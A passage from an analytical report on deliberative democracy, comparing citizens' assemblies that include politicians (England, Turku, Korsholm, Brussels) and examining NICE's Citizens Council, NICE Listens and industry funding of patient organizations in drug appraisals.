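Researchers in England and Finland compared groups of citizens and politicians with citizens-only groups, which Ireland's Convention did not have. The researchers in England concluded that politicians made the discussion worse, while those in Finland found no harm.

### Two English assemblies

*Democracy Matters* (Flinders, Ghose and colleagues, 2016) reports on two pilot citizens' assemblies about devolution, the transfer of powers from central government to the English regions. Each met over two weekends in October and November 2015. The Sheffield assembly consisted only of citizens, while the Southampton assembly also included local politicians. Eichler (2016) says each had 45 members, with 30 citizens and 15 politicians in Southampton. These were probably the planned numbers, because Participedia's *Sheffield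 Citizens' Assembly on Devolution* (2018) reports that only 32 people came to the first weekend in Sheffield and 31 to the second.

The Sheffield organizers recruited from the online panel of the polling company YouGov. They approached 5,000 people, of whom 650 completed a first questionnaire and 111 agreed to go further. The members who came were unusually political; 94 percent had voted in that year's general election, compared with 66 percent nationally. They discussed what area a new regional body should cover, how it should work and what powers it should have. The government had just offered the area a devolution deal, and 68 percent of the members voted to press for a better one.

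Public Sector Executive's *Calls for citizen assemblies to encourage democratic participation in devolution* reports that both assemblies ended up supporting a directly elected regional body, the Sheffield assembly for the whole of Yorkshire and the Southampton assembly for Hampshire and the Isle of Wight. So there is no sign that Southampton's politicians persuaded the citizens to leave power with existing councils.

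The assemblies differed more in how members experienced the discussion. Farrell and colleagues, summarizing the English results, write that citizens in Southampton were more inclined to feel that some members dominated, by which they mostly meant the politicians. Flinders and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short term, including politicians "decreases the quality of deliberation". They also wondered whether domination might shape an assembly's agenda and judgments over a longer period, but two weekends were too short to find out.

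In Sheffield too, some members thought that one person had dominated the discussions: 9 percent after the first weekend and 19 percent after the second. That is a rise from about three people to six, with no politicians present and almost the same members. A difference of a few people between Sheffield and Southampton could therefore have causes other than politicians. The cities also had different devolution plans, and the researchers did not assign citizens to them at random. With only one assembly of each kind, the study gives a reason to worry about including politicians but cannot establish their effect.

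### The Turku experiment

The Finnish researchers avoided most of these problems by assigning citizens to groups at random. In May 2020, 171 residents of Turku met online to discuss transport in the city centre, including limits on private cars, which the city council was considering as part of a new plan. The organizers had written to a random sample of 12,000 residents and paid participants 50 euros each. Värttö, Jäske and colleagues report in *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public* that 87 residents were assigned to ten citizens-only groups and 84 to eleven mixed groups. Each mixed group also had two city councillors from different parties, except one group that had a single councillor. The parties chose the councillors, most of whom had volunteered because they were interested in traffic and planning.

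The same four researchers had reported in 2022 that citizens gave similar ratings to the discussion, its inclusiveness and the event as a whole whether or not their group included councillors. The councillors' presence also made no difference to how much citizens learned or how their opinions changed. Yet 77 percent of citizens in the mixed groups said the councillors' presence helped them understand the topic. Either the councillors explained things that the knowledge questions did not cover, such as how the council works, or citizens overestimated how much they had learned from them.

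The later analysis covers citizens' attitudes to politics. All the scales below have four points, except for trust, which runs from 0 to 10.

| Average answer | Citizens-only groups, before and after | Mixed groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Support for public debates among citizens | 3.01, 3.50 | 3.04, 3.48 |
| Trust in political institutions | 6.38, 6.47 | 6.33, 6.39 |
| Belief that citizens can influence politics | 2.75, 2.76 | 2.70, 2.82 |
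| Satisfaction with the city's democracy | 2.65, 2.64 | 2.60, 2.81 |
| Familiarity with urban planning in Turku | 2.31, 2.52 | 2.38, 2.66 |

Värttö and colleagues compared groups with and without politicians after the discussion, found no significant difference on any measure, and concluded that politicians had no negative effect. But the mixed groups started slightly lower on belief in citizens' influence and on satisfaction with the city's democracy, so comparing only the final scores understates how much more they improved than the citizen-only groups. A rough calculation from the published figures that compares the changes instead gives p-values of about 0.02 for both measures.

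This is only weak evidence that the councillors helped. The researchers tested ten measures, so one or two low p-values could be due to chance, and the calculation doesn't account for how members of the same small group influence one another. Only 110 of the 171 citizens gave usable answers on satisfaction both times. Still, spending an afternoon with attentive councillors might well improve citizens' opinion of the council.

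Värttö and colleagues point out that citizens may not have seen local councillors as very different from themselves, and that national politicians might have had more effect. With only 21 groups, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Only the citizens answered the questionnaire afterwards, so the results show how councillors affected citizens, but not whether the councillors were less willing to change their own minds.

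### What people notice and what transcripts record

Another Finnish study shows why citizens' ratings of a discussion may not reveal that some participants dominated it. In early 2018 Korsholm, a municipality with a Swedish-speaking majority, was negotiating a merger with the mostly Finnish-speaking city of Vasa. Korsholm held three public events where residents and politicians talked in small groups for about two hours. For *When citizens met politicians* (2021), Strandberg, Berg and colleagues coded 3,404 contributions from these discussions.

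The politicians made more contributions than their share of the seats would suggest, and spoke more words. But politicians and citizens gave similar ratings of how equal the discussion had been. One likely reason is that citizens often asked the politicians questions. A citizen who asks what a merger would do to local schools may welcome a councillor's long answer, but the councillor can still steer the group by choosing which consequences to mention. The Turku ratings could have missed the same kind of imbalance.

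The politicians in Korsholm also scored higher on the quality of their contributions, especially on giving reasons and backing them with outside evidence. In *When the people speak*, Gerber and Mueller (2017) analyzed 500 speeches at the citizen assembly of Glarus, in Switzerland, and also found that politicians deliberated better than ordinary citizens. Politicians are practiced at justifying a position, so these scores are weak evidence that they were more open to changing it. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by Pedrini in which politicians justified their claims better than citizens did but showed less respect.

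Korsholm had no citizens-only groups, so it cannot show whether citizens would have spoken more or reasoned better without politicians. Anyone could attend, more than 70 percent of the participants were men, and most participants opposed the merger.

### Brussels: politicians as regular members

Parliaments in Belgium have made panels of citizens and politicians part of their normal work. In the Brussels regional parliament, a deliberative committee has 45 residents chosen by lottery and 15 members of parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels will allow members of the public to sit in on committees*. The city's French-speaking parliament has also adopted the model. The Walloon parliament's first committee had the same ratio, with 30 citizens and 10 members of parliament, and met for five days, according to Democracy Technologies' *Belgium impact of participation*.

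Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy* explains that the politicians come from the standing committee responsible for the topic. This leaves less room for self-selection than in Ireland or Turku, where parties could send whoever was keenest. Over four days, the members hear experts, deliberate and write recommendations, which go to the responsible ministers. The first five committees dealt with 5G networks, homelessness, citizens' role in a crisis, urban biodiversity and training that combines work with study.

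*Shortcut 9 Deliberative Committees*, published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports that citizens receive 73 euros a day and childcare, and that those who speak neither French nor Dutch can bring a relative to help. It also reports that, on average across the first five committees, 95 percent of the members of parliament said citizens had contributed constructively, and 97 percent of all participants said the debates were respectful and took everyone's opinion into account.

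These figures suggest that politicians and citizens can work together without obvious conflict. They do not show who spoke most or who shaped the recommendations, and the Korsholm case is a reason not to infer either from satisfaction. Influence over the text matters particularly in Brussels, because a politician who expects to have to defend a refusal in public has a reason to get an awkward recommendation softened while the committee is still writing it. Researchers could check for this by comparing successive drafts and recording who asked for each change.

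The parliament also evaluates each committee. OECD OPSI, the OECD's public-innovation observatory, describes a governance committee that meets after each one and includes the facilitator, the chair and two of the citizens, picked at random. This is a good way to find practical problems, but outside evaluators would be more independent than the people who run the process.

The clearest advantage of the Brussels model is its follow-up. Six to nine months after the vote on the recommendations, the parliament sends all participants a report explaining how it is carrying out each one or why it is not. Politicians then discuss the report with the citizens. The Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) has since suggested that organizers plan for reasoned responses and citizen follow-up committees from the start.

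A government that has to respond to recommendations can still reject them. Europe Goes Local, a European youth-work network, describes the Brussels recommendations as something "all political actors are taking on board", which sounds more like promotion than evaluation. A count of the recommendations that changed a policy would be better evidence, if it excluded those the government had already planned to carry out.

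### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways that could explain why politicians seemed to dominate in some places and not in others.

| Forum | Length | Politicians | Topic | Evidence on domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Over a year | Mostly national, a third of seats | Constitution | Few complaints, but politicians spoke more often per seat |
| Southampton | Two weekends | Local, a third of planned seats | Devolution | More complaints than in Sheffield |
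| Turku | One online event | Local, about a fifth of members | City transport | Ratings similar to those of citizens-only groups |
| Korsholm | Two hours | Local, about a quarter of each group | Municipal merger | Politicians spoke more than their share, but ratings were similar |
| Brussels | Four days | Regional, a quarter of seats | Varied | Nearly all participants called the debates respectful |

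Ireland's process may have gone better than Southampton's partly because it was longer. But Turku's citizens had much less time together than Southampton's and reported no problem, so citizens in a short process do not always perceive domination.

The seniority of the politicians does not explain the pattern either, since the national politicians in Ireland did not cause more complaints than the local ones in Southampton. Ireland and Southampton also planned to give politicians the same share of seats, so the planned share does not explain their different results. The share could still matter, because two councillors in a group of nine or ten have fewer chances to take over than three in a group of eight.

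The effect of facilitation is harder to judge. Ireland, Korsholm and Sheffield all used trained facilitators, though Sheffield's were not professionals. The Turku organizers sent participants written discussion rules in advance. A skilled facilitator can stop a councillor from talking too long, but may do less about citizens who keep asking the councillor what to think.

The topic fits the pattern somewhat better. Devolution and the merger concerned the powers of the bodies on which local politicians sat, so the politicians had more to say, and more to lose, than they did over cycle lanes. In Ireland, complaints of domination were also most common when the Convention discussed elections and parliament. This is only a conjecture from a handful of cases, and citizens in Korsholm did not find the discussion unequal.

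None of these researchers tested the explanations by changing one feature at a time. The Turku researchers randomly varied only whether councillors were present. The same design could test the other explanations, for example by giving some groups one councillor and others four, or by having half the groups discuss the council's own powers.

### From politicians to interest groups

These studies are of limited use to convenors who want to seat interest groups alongside citizens, because politicians differ from interest-group delegates. A politician usually answers to a broad electorate and has to weigh many issues against one another, while a motorists' association delegate represents people who joined because of a single issue. Politicians also have a say in what happens next, and a delegate has no vote on the council. If Turku's citizens did become more confident of their influence, it may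 have been because councillors were listening to them.

Politicians can also have little freedom to change position, so Värttö and colleagues recommend holding a mixed panel before the parties announce theirs, while politicians can still respond to what they hear. This would be harder to arrange with interest groups, because many of them exist to defend a position they have already announced.

Farrell and colleagues note that earlier research on mixing citizens with other participants mostly concerned public officials or citizen advocates, as in work on race relations in Birmingham. The experiment in Turku and the pilots in England instead mixed citizens with politicians. A closer test of stakeholder panels would repeat the Turku experiment with delegates representing motorists, cyclists and shopkeepers in place of the councillors. The researchers would need to record who spoke and who changed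 the text, ask citizens how the discussion felt, and survey the delegates privately before and after it.

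## NICE: a citizens' council on the values behind health spending

A convenor can also divide a decision between experts and citizens instead of seating them together. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) began doing this in 2002. Its expert committees judged individual treatments, while a standing panel of citizens advised on the values the committees should apply.

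NICE tells the National Health Service (NHS) which treatments are worth paying for. The government created it in 1999, partly because patients' access to a treatment depended on where they lived. The NHS in England has to fund whatever NICE recommends through two of its programmes, which mostly assess drugs (Charlton, 2019, *NICE and Fair?*).

### Scientific judgments and social value judgments

NICE compares treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health, such as two years at half the quality. Suppose the usual treatment for a disease costs £10,000 and gives a patient two QALYs, while a new drug costs £34,000 and gives three. The cost of each extra QALY is

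$$\frac{£34{,}000-£10{,}000}{3-2} = £24{,}000.$$

Rawlins, then NICE's chair, and Culyer, its former vice chair, describe the cost limits NICE used at the time in *National Institute for Clinical Excellence and its value judgments* (2004). NICE was unlikely to reject a treatment on cost alone if it cost £5,000 to £15,000 per extra QALY. Above £25,000 to £35,000, NICE needed special reasons to approve a treatment, because paying for it would probably deny other patients better-value treatment.

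They distinguish scientific value judgments, which concern the evidence, such as whether a small trial is reliable enough to use, from social value judgments, which concern what is good for society. NICE had to make both when it assessed the leukaemia drug imatinib. The drug cost an estimated £49,000 per QALY for patients at the most advanced stage of one form of the disease. NICE approved it for those who had never taken it, reasoning that the health service should have offered it to them earlier. Whether that reason justified the cost was a social value judgment that no trial could settle.

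The committees consisted of clinicians, health managers, statisticians, economists, and patients or their advocates, so they were well qualified to judge evidence. But Rawlins and Culyer concede that NICE and its advisers had "no particular legitimacy" to decide the social values of everyone who used the NHS. NICE set up the Citizens Council to find out what the public thought.

The two kinds of judgment are hard to separate. The QALY measures quality of life by mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and Rawlins and Culyer acknowledge that choosing these dimensions is itself a value judgment. NICE had to decide which value judgments to refer to the citizens and which to leave within the method.

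### Thirty members, but no lottery

The Council had 30 members, none with links to the NHS. Davies, Wetherell and Barnett (2006) studied its early years in *Citizens at the centre*. Their closing chapter, *Reframing citizen deliberation*, records that many people volunteered. Vision 21, a firm working for NICE, selected members to match a demographic profile of the population. The first group included an electrician from Widnes and an unemployed aspiring writer from Bristol, according to the appendix *Members of the Citizens Council, 2002-05*.

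NICE recruited the council through open application and demographic balancing rather than by random selection, so everyone in the pool had wanted to advise it on health care. NICE did draw lots to decide who left, and by the fourth meeting ten members chosen this way were replaced by newcomers recruited in the same way as the original members.

The Council met once or twice a year. Members heard experts with different views, worked through exercises and discussed the question among themselves. NICE then published the Council's report for public comment, and its board considered the report and a summary of the comments before deciding how to use them (Haslam, 2016, *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*). The Council had no direct part in decisions about particular treatments, but it helped shape *Social value judgements*, the guidance NICE issued for its committees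 in 2005 and revised in 2008.

### Should a patient's age count?

At its third meeting, in November 2003, the Council considered whether NICE should take age into account. NICE reworded its question after the members asked for clarification. The NICE Citizens Council (2003) reported that by the end every member thought age should count in some circumstances.

According to Rawlins and Culyer, the Council advised NICE to consider age when it indicates how much a patient stands to gain or how great the risk is, but not to be more generous to people merely because of their age or social role. Suppose a £90,000 operation saves patients from a fatal illness, and a typical 40-year-old gains 30 QALYs from it while a typical 85-year-old gains three. The operation then costs £3,000 per QALY for the 40-year-old and £30,000 per QALY for the 85-year-old. The Council's advice would let NICE take this difference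 into account, but not favour a parent of young children over a pensioner who would gain just as many QALYs.

The Council was not unanimous on the second point. Culyer (2009), in *Deliberative processes in decisions about health care technologies*, quotes the report's statement that 22 members "felt very strongly" that NICE should not be more generous to certain age groups because of their social roles. He calls the recommendation somewhat ambiguous. The quoted sentence leaves open, for instance, whether younger people deserve priority because they have lived fewer years.

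NICE's policy largely followed the advice. Under the 2008 edition of *Social value judgements*, NICE could restrict a treatment to people above or below a certain age only if there was clear evidence that it worked better for them, or if fairness to society or the law required it. But the Council probably confirmed existing practice more than it changed it. Rawlins and Culyer write that most of NICE's appraisals had already assumed that a QALY was worth the same whoever gained it.

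### The rule of rescue

The Council's advice on the "rule of rescue" was harder for NICE to accept. The rule is a supposed duty to save identifiable people in immediate danger whatever the cost, as when a country spends heavily to search for one sailor lost at sea. It conflicts with the QALY, which gives a year of life the same weight whether or not the person who gains it can be identified.

*Rule of rescue* (2006) reports that the Council supported such a rule, by 21 votes to 6 according to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*. Most members thought that people in "desperate and exceptional circumstances" should sometimes get more help than a calculation of costs and benefits would justify, and that society would be diminished if the NHS never gave it. They did not, however, want the NHS to save lives at any price.

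NICE rejected the advice in the 2008 edition of *Social value judgements*. It argued that when money is limited, spending heavily on one patient may leave others without the care they need. NICE's clinical director told The Independent that a formal rule was unnecessary because the existing guidance already allowed for exceptional cases. NICE and the Council were closer than the vote suggests, since both accepted limits and exceptions to them. But the Council wanted danger to life to be a recognized reason for an exception, while NICE wanted to leave the decision to its committees.

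There is a good argument for NICE's position. *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue* (2008) accepts that a humane society should allow exceptions for identified individuals, but doubts that national policy should exempt a whole group of unidentified people from the usual limits. NICE's decisions are mostly about unidentified people. When it considers a cancer drug, it does not know who will need the drug next year or which other patients would lose out if it were funded.

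Both the drug industry and NICE had a stake in this question. The industry was pressing NICE to apply the rule, which would have helped it sell expensive drugs. The Council's majority also wanted the rule applied, but there is no sign that companies had influenced the vote, and concern for a dying patient is enough to explain it. The rule would have made it harder for NICE to keep its recommendations within a limited budget.

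NICE soon became more generous to dying patients anyway. In November 2008 it asked the Council when, if ever, it should approve treatments that cost more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The Council's *Departing from the threshold* reports that only two of the 29 members present opposed all exceptions. In 2009 NICE adopted end-of-life rules that in effect raised the limit to £50,000 for drugs that extended life by at least three months in patients expected to live less than about two years. The Council's votes may have helped, but Charlton links the change to public and political protest after NICE rejected several cancer drugs in 2008. She adds that surveys and the Council's discussions suggest that fair-minded people might not support some of the values behind NICE's fixed rules.

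### What researchers saw in the first four meetings

For their ethnographic study, Davies and colleagues analysed 64 hours of video and audio recordings of the Council at work. They closely observed what people did and said instead of relying on what members remembered afterwards. They also used transcripts to measure the discussion at the first three meetings, but did not have time for a full count of the fourth.

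The chapter *Better by design?* concludes that deliberation does not come naturally when organizers put citizens in a room, and that it demands "artful performances" from members, organizers and facilitators. A facilitator has to judge when to let an argument run and when to stop it, and someone then has to turn a day of conversation into conclusions a board can use.

After the first meeting, NICE and the facilitators changed the kinds of session, the balance between them and the style of facilitation, and they made further changes as they gained experience. Davies and colleagues report encouraging results from the second and third meetings. In another chapter, *Reactions, reflections and reworkings*, they describe a "perceptible rise" in deliberation and say that the changes gave citizens more room to act as experts themselves, but that important challenges remained.

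The redesign may not explain all of the improvement, because the members had also had more practice by the second and third meetings. The fourth meeting, when a third of the members were new, could have helped to separate the two explanations. If practice mattered most, the newcomers should have deliberated less well than the veterans under the same format. But the researchers had no full count for that meeting. They also gave NICE substantial feedback between the second and third meetings, at its request, so they were partly assessing a format they had influenced.

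NICE had replaced ten members because it feared that they would become "institutionalised" and lose their common-sense outlook as they learned more about health debates. In doing so, it chose to give up some of the Council's experience. A member who has attended three meetings is better able to notice when a briefing leaves something out. As the Council learned more, it became less like the public it was supposed to speak for, but it would also have been harder to steer.

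NICE also had to consider its reputation. Davies and colleagues describe how its staff presented the Council to potentially hostile outside groups and reinterpreted the Council's early difficulties for NICE's steering committee. The Council had to be a good place for citizens to deliberate, but it also had to be useful to NICE, and other groups had to see it as useful.

### How far the Council depended on NICE

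Members could deal with technical questions if someone explained what was at stake. In 2011 NICE consulted them on discounting, the practice of giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, a QALY gained 30 years from now counts as only

$$\frac{1}{1.035^{30}} \approx 0.36$$

of a QALY today. At 1.5 percent it counts as 0.64. The lower rate therefore favours treatments that save children, who have many years ahead of them. The Council gave qualified support to using different rates but was reluctant to draw up a definitive list of the factors that should decide when to do so.

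The timing of that consultation illustrates the Council's weakness, because the Council was reviewing a policy that NICE had already adopted. According to Charlton, NICE had introduced the lower rate for special cases some months earlier, after the public criticized a provisional decision against a drug for a rare childhood bone cancer.

NICE controlled most of the process in other ways too. A committee of its board chose the questions. Before the Council first met, a health minister told Parliament that briefing its members would be a matter for NICE (Hansard, 2002). When the Council considered the severity of illness in 2008, NICE supplied both the question and the briefing paper (NICE Citizens Council, *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness*, 2008). Vision 21, which recruited members, also ran meetings. Watts wrote one of the Council's reports, *Inequalities in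 Health* (2006), on the members' behalf.

The vote on the rule of rescue is good evidence that NICE did not use this control to dictate the answers. Control over the questions probably mattered more. In 1999 NICE allowed its committees to consider whether a treatment would help patients work. Charlton traces how successive manuals narrowed this permission and then removed it. The exclusion appears 45 pages into a 95-page manual, as a technical requirement. Whether to value a patient's ability to work is a social question, but a citizens' council that waits for its convenor's questions has little chance to object when the convenor treats the matter as technical.

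### The end of the Council and NICE Listens

The Council's last known meeting, on 10 and 11 November 2015, was about the use of anonymized care records (NICE Citizens Council, *What ethical and practical issues need to be considered*, 2015). In March 2016, Haslam, then NICE's chair, still described the Council as meeting once a year. It is unclear why the meetings stopped.

One likely reason is that NICE had less use for general advice. Charlton found that NICE had moved from broad principles, which left committees to weigh each case, to fixed rules such as the £50,000 limit for treatments at the end of life. Several people she interviewed said that committees no longer regularly consulted *Social value judgements*. NICE introduced the first of these rules while the Council was still meeting, so they were not simply a replacement for it. Culyer had warned in 2009 that a formula can hide the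 value judgments built into it, which makes them harder for outsiders to challenge.

In 2020 NICE replaced *Social value judgements* with a shorter set of principles. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, compared the new text with the 2008 edition and found that the share devoted to procedure had risen from 15 to 45 percent, while the share on the grounds for decisions had fallen from 50 to 32 percent.

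That December NICE proposed a new way of consulting the public, which *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* describes as more tailored to each question. The resulting programme, NICE Listens, recruits new participants for every topic and hires contractors to run the workshops. NICE lists four dialogues in the programme.

| Topic | Workshops held | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Health inequalities | October and November 2021 | 28 |
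| Environmental sustainability | October and November 2022 | 23 |
| Which subjects NICE should prioritize | November and December 2023 | 56 |
| Health gains in severe disease | July to September 2025 | 23 |

New participants have had no time to absorb NICE's outlook, but they disperse when the dialogue ends, so none of them will be at the next one to ask what happened to their advice. Outside contractors make the discussion more independent, but NICE still chooses the topics, in consultation with its partners, and can decide how to interpret the findings. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *NICE Listens Prioritisation dialogue* (2024) reported that participants in the 2023 dialogue wanted NICE to define need broadly, explain its decisions openly, favour work with a direct impact and support fairness. NICE then developed its own recommendations from the findings.

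The latest dialogue returned to whether NICE should take the severity of a disease into account, which the Council had discussed in January 2008. NICE had since introduced a "severity modifier", which gives more weight to health gains for people with more severe conditions. As with discounting, the public discussed the change after it was made. *NICE, severity and the politics of value* (Bevan, 2026) reports that participants attended four workshops on whether such weighting was right and why, and that NICE published the research shortly before Christmas 2025. NICE is using the findings to design a survey of a large, representative sample of the English public. The survey can estimate how common the views from the workshops are, which 23 participants cannot show, but most of its respondents will not have spent four workshops thinking about the question.

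## Patient organizations and lay members in decisions on individual treatments

NICE consults members of the public about values, but when it judges a particular drug, it consults patients and the charities that represent them. They know the disease firsthand and usually want the drug. Many of the charities also receive money from the drug's manufacturer.

### One drug's route through NICE

In February 2023 NICE recommended ataluren, a drug for one genetic form of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The evidence included two randomized trials with 230 patients, which measured how far patients could walk in six minutes at week 48. German reviewers rated the added benefit as minor, and French reviewers found no improvement on existing care.

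Patient organizations are the first to speak for patients in a NICE appraisal. According to *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment* (Mandeville, Barker and colleagues, 2019), an organization can comment on the scope, which defines the patients, rival treatments and outcomes that NICE will consider, and then submit written evidence. It can also nominate a patient expert, ideally someone who has the disease and has used the treatment, to give written and spoken evidence to the committee. If the committee is inclined to refuse the drug, the organization can comment on the draft guidance, and it can appeal against the final version. In the appraisal of ataluren, Muscular Dystrophy UK and Action Duchenne submitted evidence, and two patient experts wrote statements.

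The committee, not these people, makes the decision, and its lay members have the same say as its clinicians and economists. In Germany, patient representatives on the committee that makes similar decisions can join the discussion and propose resolutions but cannot vote, according to *Priority setting, equitable access and public involvement in health care*. In the United States, patient representatives vote on the committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration on drugs, according to *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*.

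In *How are patient inputs considered in HTA?*, Gentilini and Rana (2024) compared what patients wrote with what the committee later acknowledged in 15 appraisals of drugs for ultra-rare diseases, including ataluren. (HTA is health technology assessment, the kind of review that NICE carries out.) They sorted patients' points into 16 themes, and the ataluren patients raised all of them. In its final document on ataluren, the committee explicitly credited patients on six: mental health, daily life, the burden on carers, symptoms, the clinical evidence and the economic evidence. It did not credit them on side effects, how easy the drug is to take or what treatment costs a family. It may still have considered those points, since Gentilini and Rana counted only explicit references to patients.

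### What patients know, and whether it changes decisions

In 14 of the 15 appraisals, the main trials measured a surrogate, an outcome that researchers expect to go along with what patients care about. One example is a walking test, which cannot measure what a drug does for someone who already uses a wheelchair. Patients and parents can supply some of the missing information. Gentilini and Rana quote statements from patients and parents who described spending four hours a week attached to a drip, hurting their backs lifting a disabled child, and paying for flights to get treatment abroad. One submission included the argument that a depression questionnaire was a poor measure of mental health.

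Much of what patients wrote was not new to the committee. Manufacturers had covered 82 percent of the same themes and doctors 45 percent. What patients added was mostly about access to care, the treatment's effect on mental health, and families' costs. Committees credited patients on about half the themes they raised, but never on mental health and at most once on costs.

Crediting patients does not show that they influenced a decision. NICE approved a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy after crediting patients on 9 percent of their themes, but refused afamelanotide, a drug for people who get severe pain from sunlight, after crediting them on 29 percent. Gentilini and Rana cite a study by Chang that found no statistically significant link between patient groups' submissions and favourable decisions by NICE or its Scottish counterpart. Such comparisons leave out many other influences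 on a decision, so they are weak evidence that patients make no difference. Gentilini and Rana's own study cannot show whether patients can alter a decision or only help the committee understand the disease. To find out, they suggest following a single appraisal through all its documents.

*Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* describes interviews with people who review and pay for cancer drugs in Canada. They valued submissions with information they could not get elsewhere, such as which side effects patients would accept in return for a benefit. They thought emotional appeals detracted from the process. But Gentilini and Rana point out that people who work within such a system may be reluctant to call patient involvement a token gesture.

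Even less is known about lay members. The studies above concern patients who give evidence, and none counts how often lay members speak or compares their votes with their colleagues'. Mandeville and colleagues found NICE's published minutes too standardized to analyse, so a researcher would need recordings of meetings, like those that Davies and colleagues used to study the Citizens Council. Other committee members may be sceptical when lay members repeat what patients have said. In a study by Barnes that Gentilini and Rana cite, committee members distrusted patients' evidence because they suspected it represented the views of drug companies.

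### Who pays the patient organizations

The suspicion has some basis. Mandeville and colleagues examined 41 appraisals that NICE published in 2015 and 2016. Fifty-three patient organizations contributed to these appraisals, 117 times in total. The researchers searched the organizations' accounts and websites, companies' payment disclosures, and declarations to NICE. They found that 38 of the 53 organizations (72 percent) had accepted money from the drug's manufacturer or a competitor in the year of the appraisal or the year before. Thirty-four (64 percent) had accepted money from the manufacturer.

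NICE's committees knew about few of these payments to patient organizations. An organization had to declare its funding only if it nominated an expert, so those that submitted just written evidence did not have to. Mandeville and colleagues found 144 interests in total, counting money from manufacturers and money from competitors separately.

| Financial interests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
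| Known to the committee | 30 | 21% |
| Covered by NICE's rule but unknown to the committee | 43 | 30% |
| Not covered by the rule | 71 | 49% |

Full compliance with the disclosure rules would therefore have revealed only about half of the interests. Organizations had little to gain from hiding them, because NICE let every representative who declared an interest at a meeting stay and give evidence. Some failures to declare interests may have been due to carelessness or confusion about what counted.

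Drug companies supplied a median of only about 3 percent of an organization's income, although one organization received nearly 70 percent from three manufacturers. Of the 76 patient experts who testified, 52 were employees, trustees or medical directors of the organization that nominated them. These 52 were delegates, as defined at the start of this comparison, as well as or instead of patients, and delegates may have a reason to protect their organization's funders.

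Jeremy Taylor, who led an umbrella group of patient organizations, thought the study was fair but not especially new. In *Financial interests of patient organisations* (2019), he says it is an exaggeration to call such groups beholden to industry, and argues that NICE should require disclosure but not exclude anyone. Mandeville and colleagues recommended that organizations declare relevant funding every time they contribute to an appraisal.

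NICE later asked about funding on its submission form, but not consistently. In five of the 15 appraisals that Gentilini and Rana studied, the form had a question about links with the tobacco industry instead. In another, no organization submitted evidence. Their table lists money from the drug's developer in all nine remaining appraisals, although their text gives the number as eight. The two organizations in the ataluren appraisal reported £64,412 and £60,000 from the drug's manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics. Without each organization's total income, a committee could not tell whether the organization depended on the money.

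Industry funding is common elsewhere too.

| Place | Organizations or submissions | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2012 to 2018 | 372 submissions on drug funding | 87% declared ties to drug companies |
| Canada, 2022 to 2023 | 180 submissions on drug funding | 87% came from groups that disclosed ties |
| European Union, 2006 to 2008 | 23 organizations eligible to work with the medicines regulator | 65% had industry funding, averaging about half of total income |
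| United States | 289 organizations | Health companies supplied 45% of income on average |

The Canadian figures come from *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin, 2019) and *Information About Canadian Patient Groups’ Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025). Mandeville and colleagues cite the other two. The 2025 study compared groups' declarations with their websites and with companies' own lists, and found all three incomplete and inconsistent. In Britain, 74 companies paid 341 patient organizations in 2020, according to *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK* (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023).

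### Whether funding changes positions

These figures show that funding exists, but not whether it changed anyone's position. Lexchin's 2019 study compared the views of groups that had and had not received money. Two readers classified each group's view of the drug without knowing which groups had been funded.

| Ties that the group declared | Submissions | Positive about the drug |
|---|---|---|
| To the drug's manufacturer | 216 | 191 (88%) |
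| Only to other companies | 29 | 29 (100%) |
| None | 23 | 22 (96%) |

Groups without company funding were at least as enthusiastic as those with it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that companies buy support that patients would otherwise withhold, because nearly every group wants a new treatment for its members, and funding could hardly make them more favourable.

A better test is a case where the sponsor would like the drug to fail. Lexchin looked separately at submissions on near-copies of existing biological drugs, which compete with the originals. Of eight submissions from groups with ties only to the original manufacturer, three were negative, three neutral and two positive. The one submission from a group with ties only to the near-copy's manufacturer was positive. We would expect this pattern if funding influenced the groups' views, but there were only nine submissions.

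Mandeville and colleagues cite a larger test, a study of responses to the guidelines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposed on prescribing opioid painkillers for chronic pain. Groups funded by opioid manufacturers were significantly more likely to object to the guidelines than groups without industry support. More generally, *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the few studies that had compared groups' funding with their positions and found that funded groups tended to favour their sponsors.

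The money may not have caused the agreement. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* points out that companies are more likely to fund groups whose priorities already match their own. An opioid manufacturer, for example, would be likely to fund a pain charity that has always wanted easier access to opioids. Neither the Canadian comparison nor the opioid study followed groups before and after they accepted money, so neither shows that funding changed a group's position. Mandeville and colleagues tried to test whether undisclosed interests affected NICE's decisions, but they had too few decisions for a clear result and left the analysis out.

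Funding could also matter without changing anybody's opinion. A group may sincerely support a drug but avoid criticizing its price. Company money may help some groups take part while others stay away. The typical ultra-rare appraisal had evidence from one organization, and Gentilini and Rana suspect that many smaller groups lack the money and expertise to contribute. A committee could then hear honest testimony from an unrepresentative set of patients. Disclosing the funding would not fix this, but paying groups for their time might.

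### A citizens' jury on drugs for ultra-rare diseases

Even an independent patient organization represents only one side of a funding decision. The patients who lose out when NICE funds a drug seldom know it, and they send no representative to the meeting. *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* (Stafinski, Street and colleagues, 2022) describes a citizens' jury in Alberta, Canada, that had to consider both sides when asked which criteria should guide public funding of expensive treatments for ultra-rare conditions.

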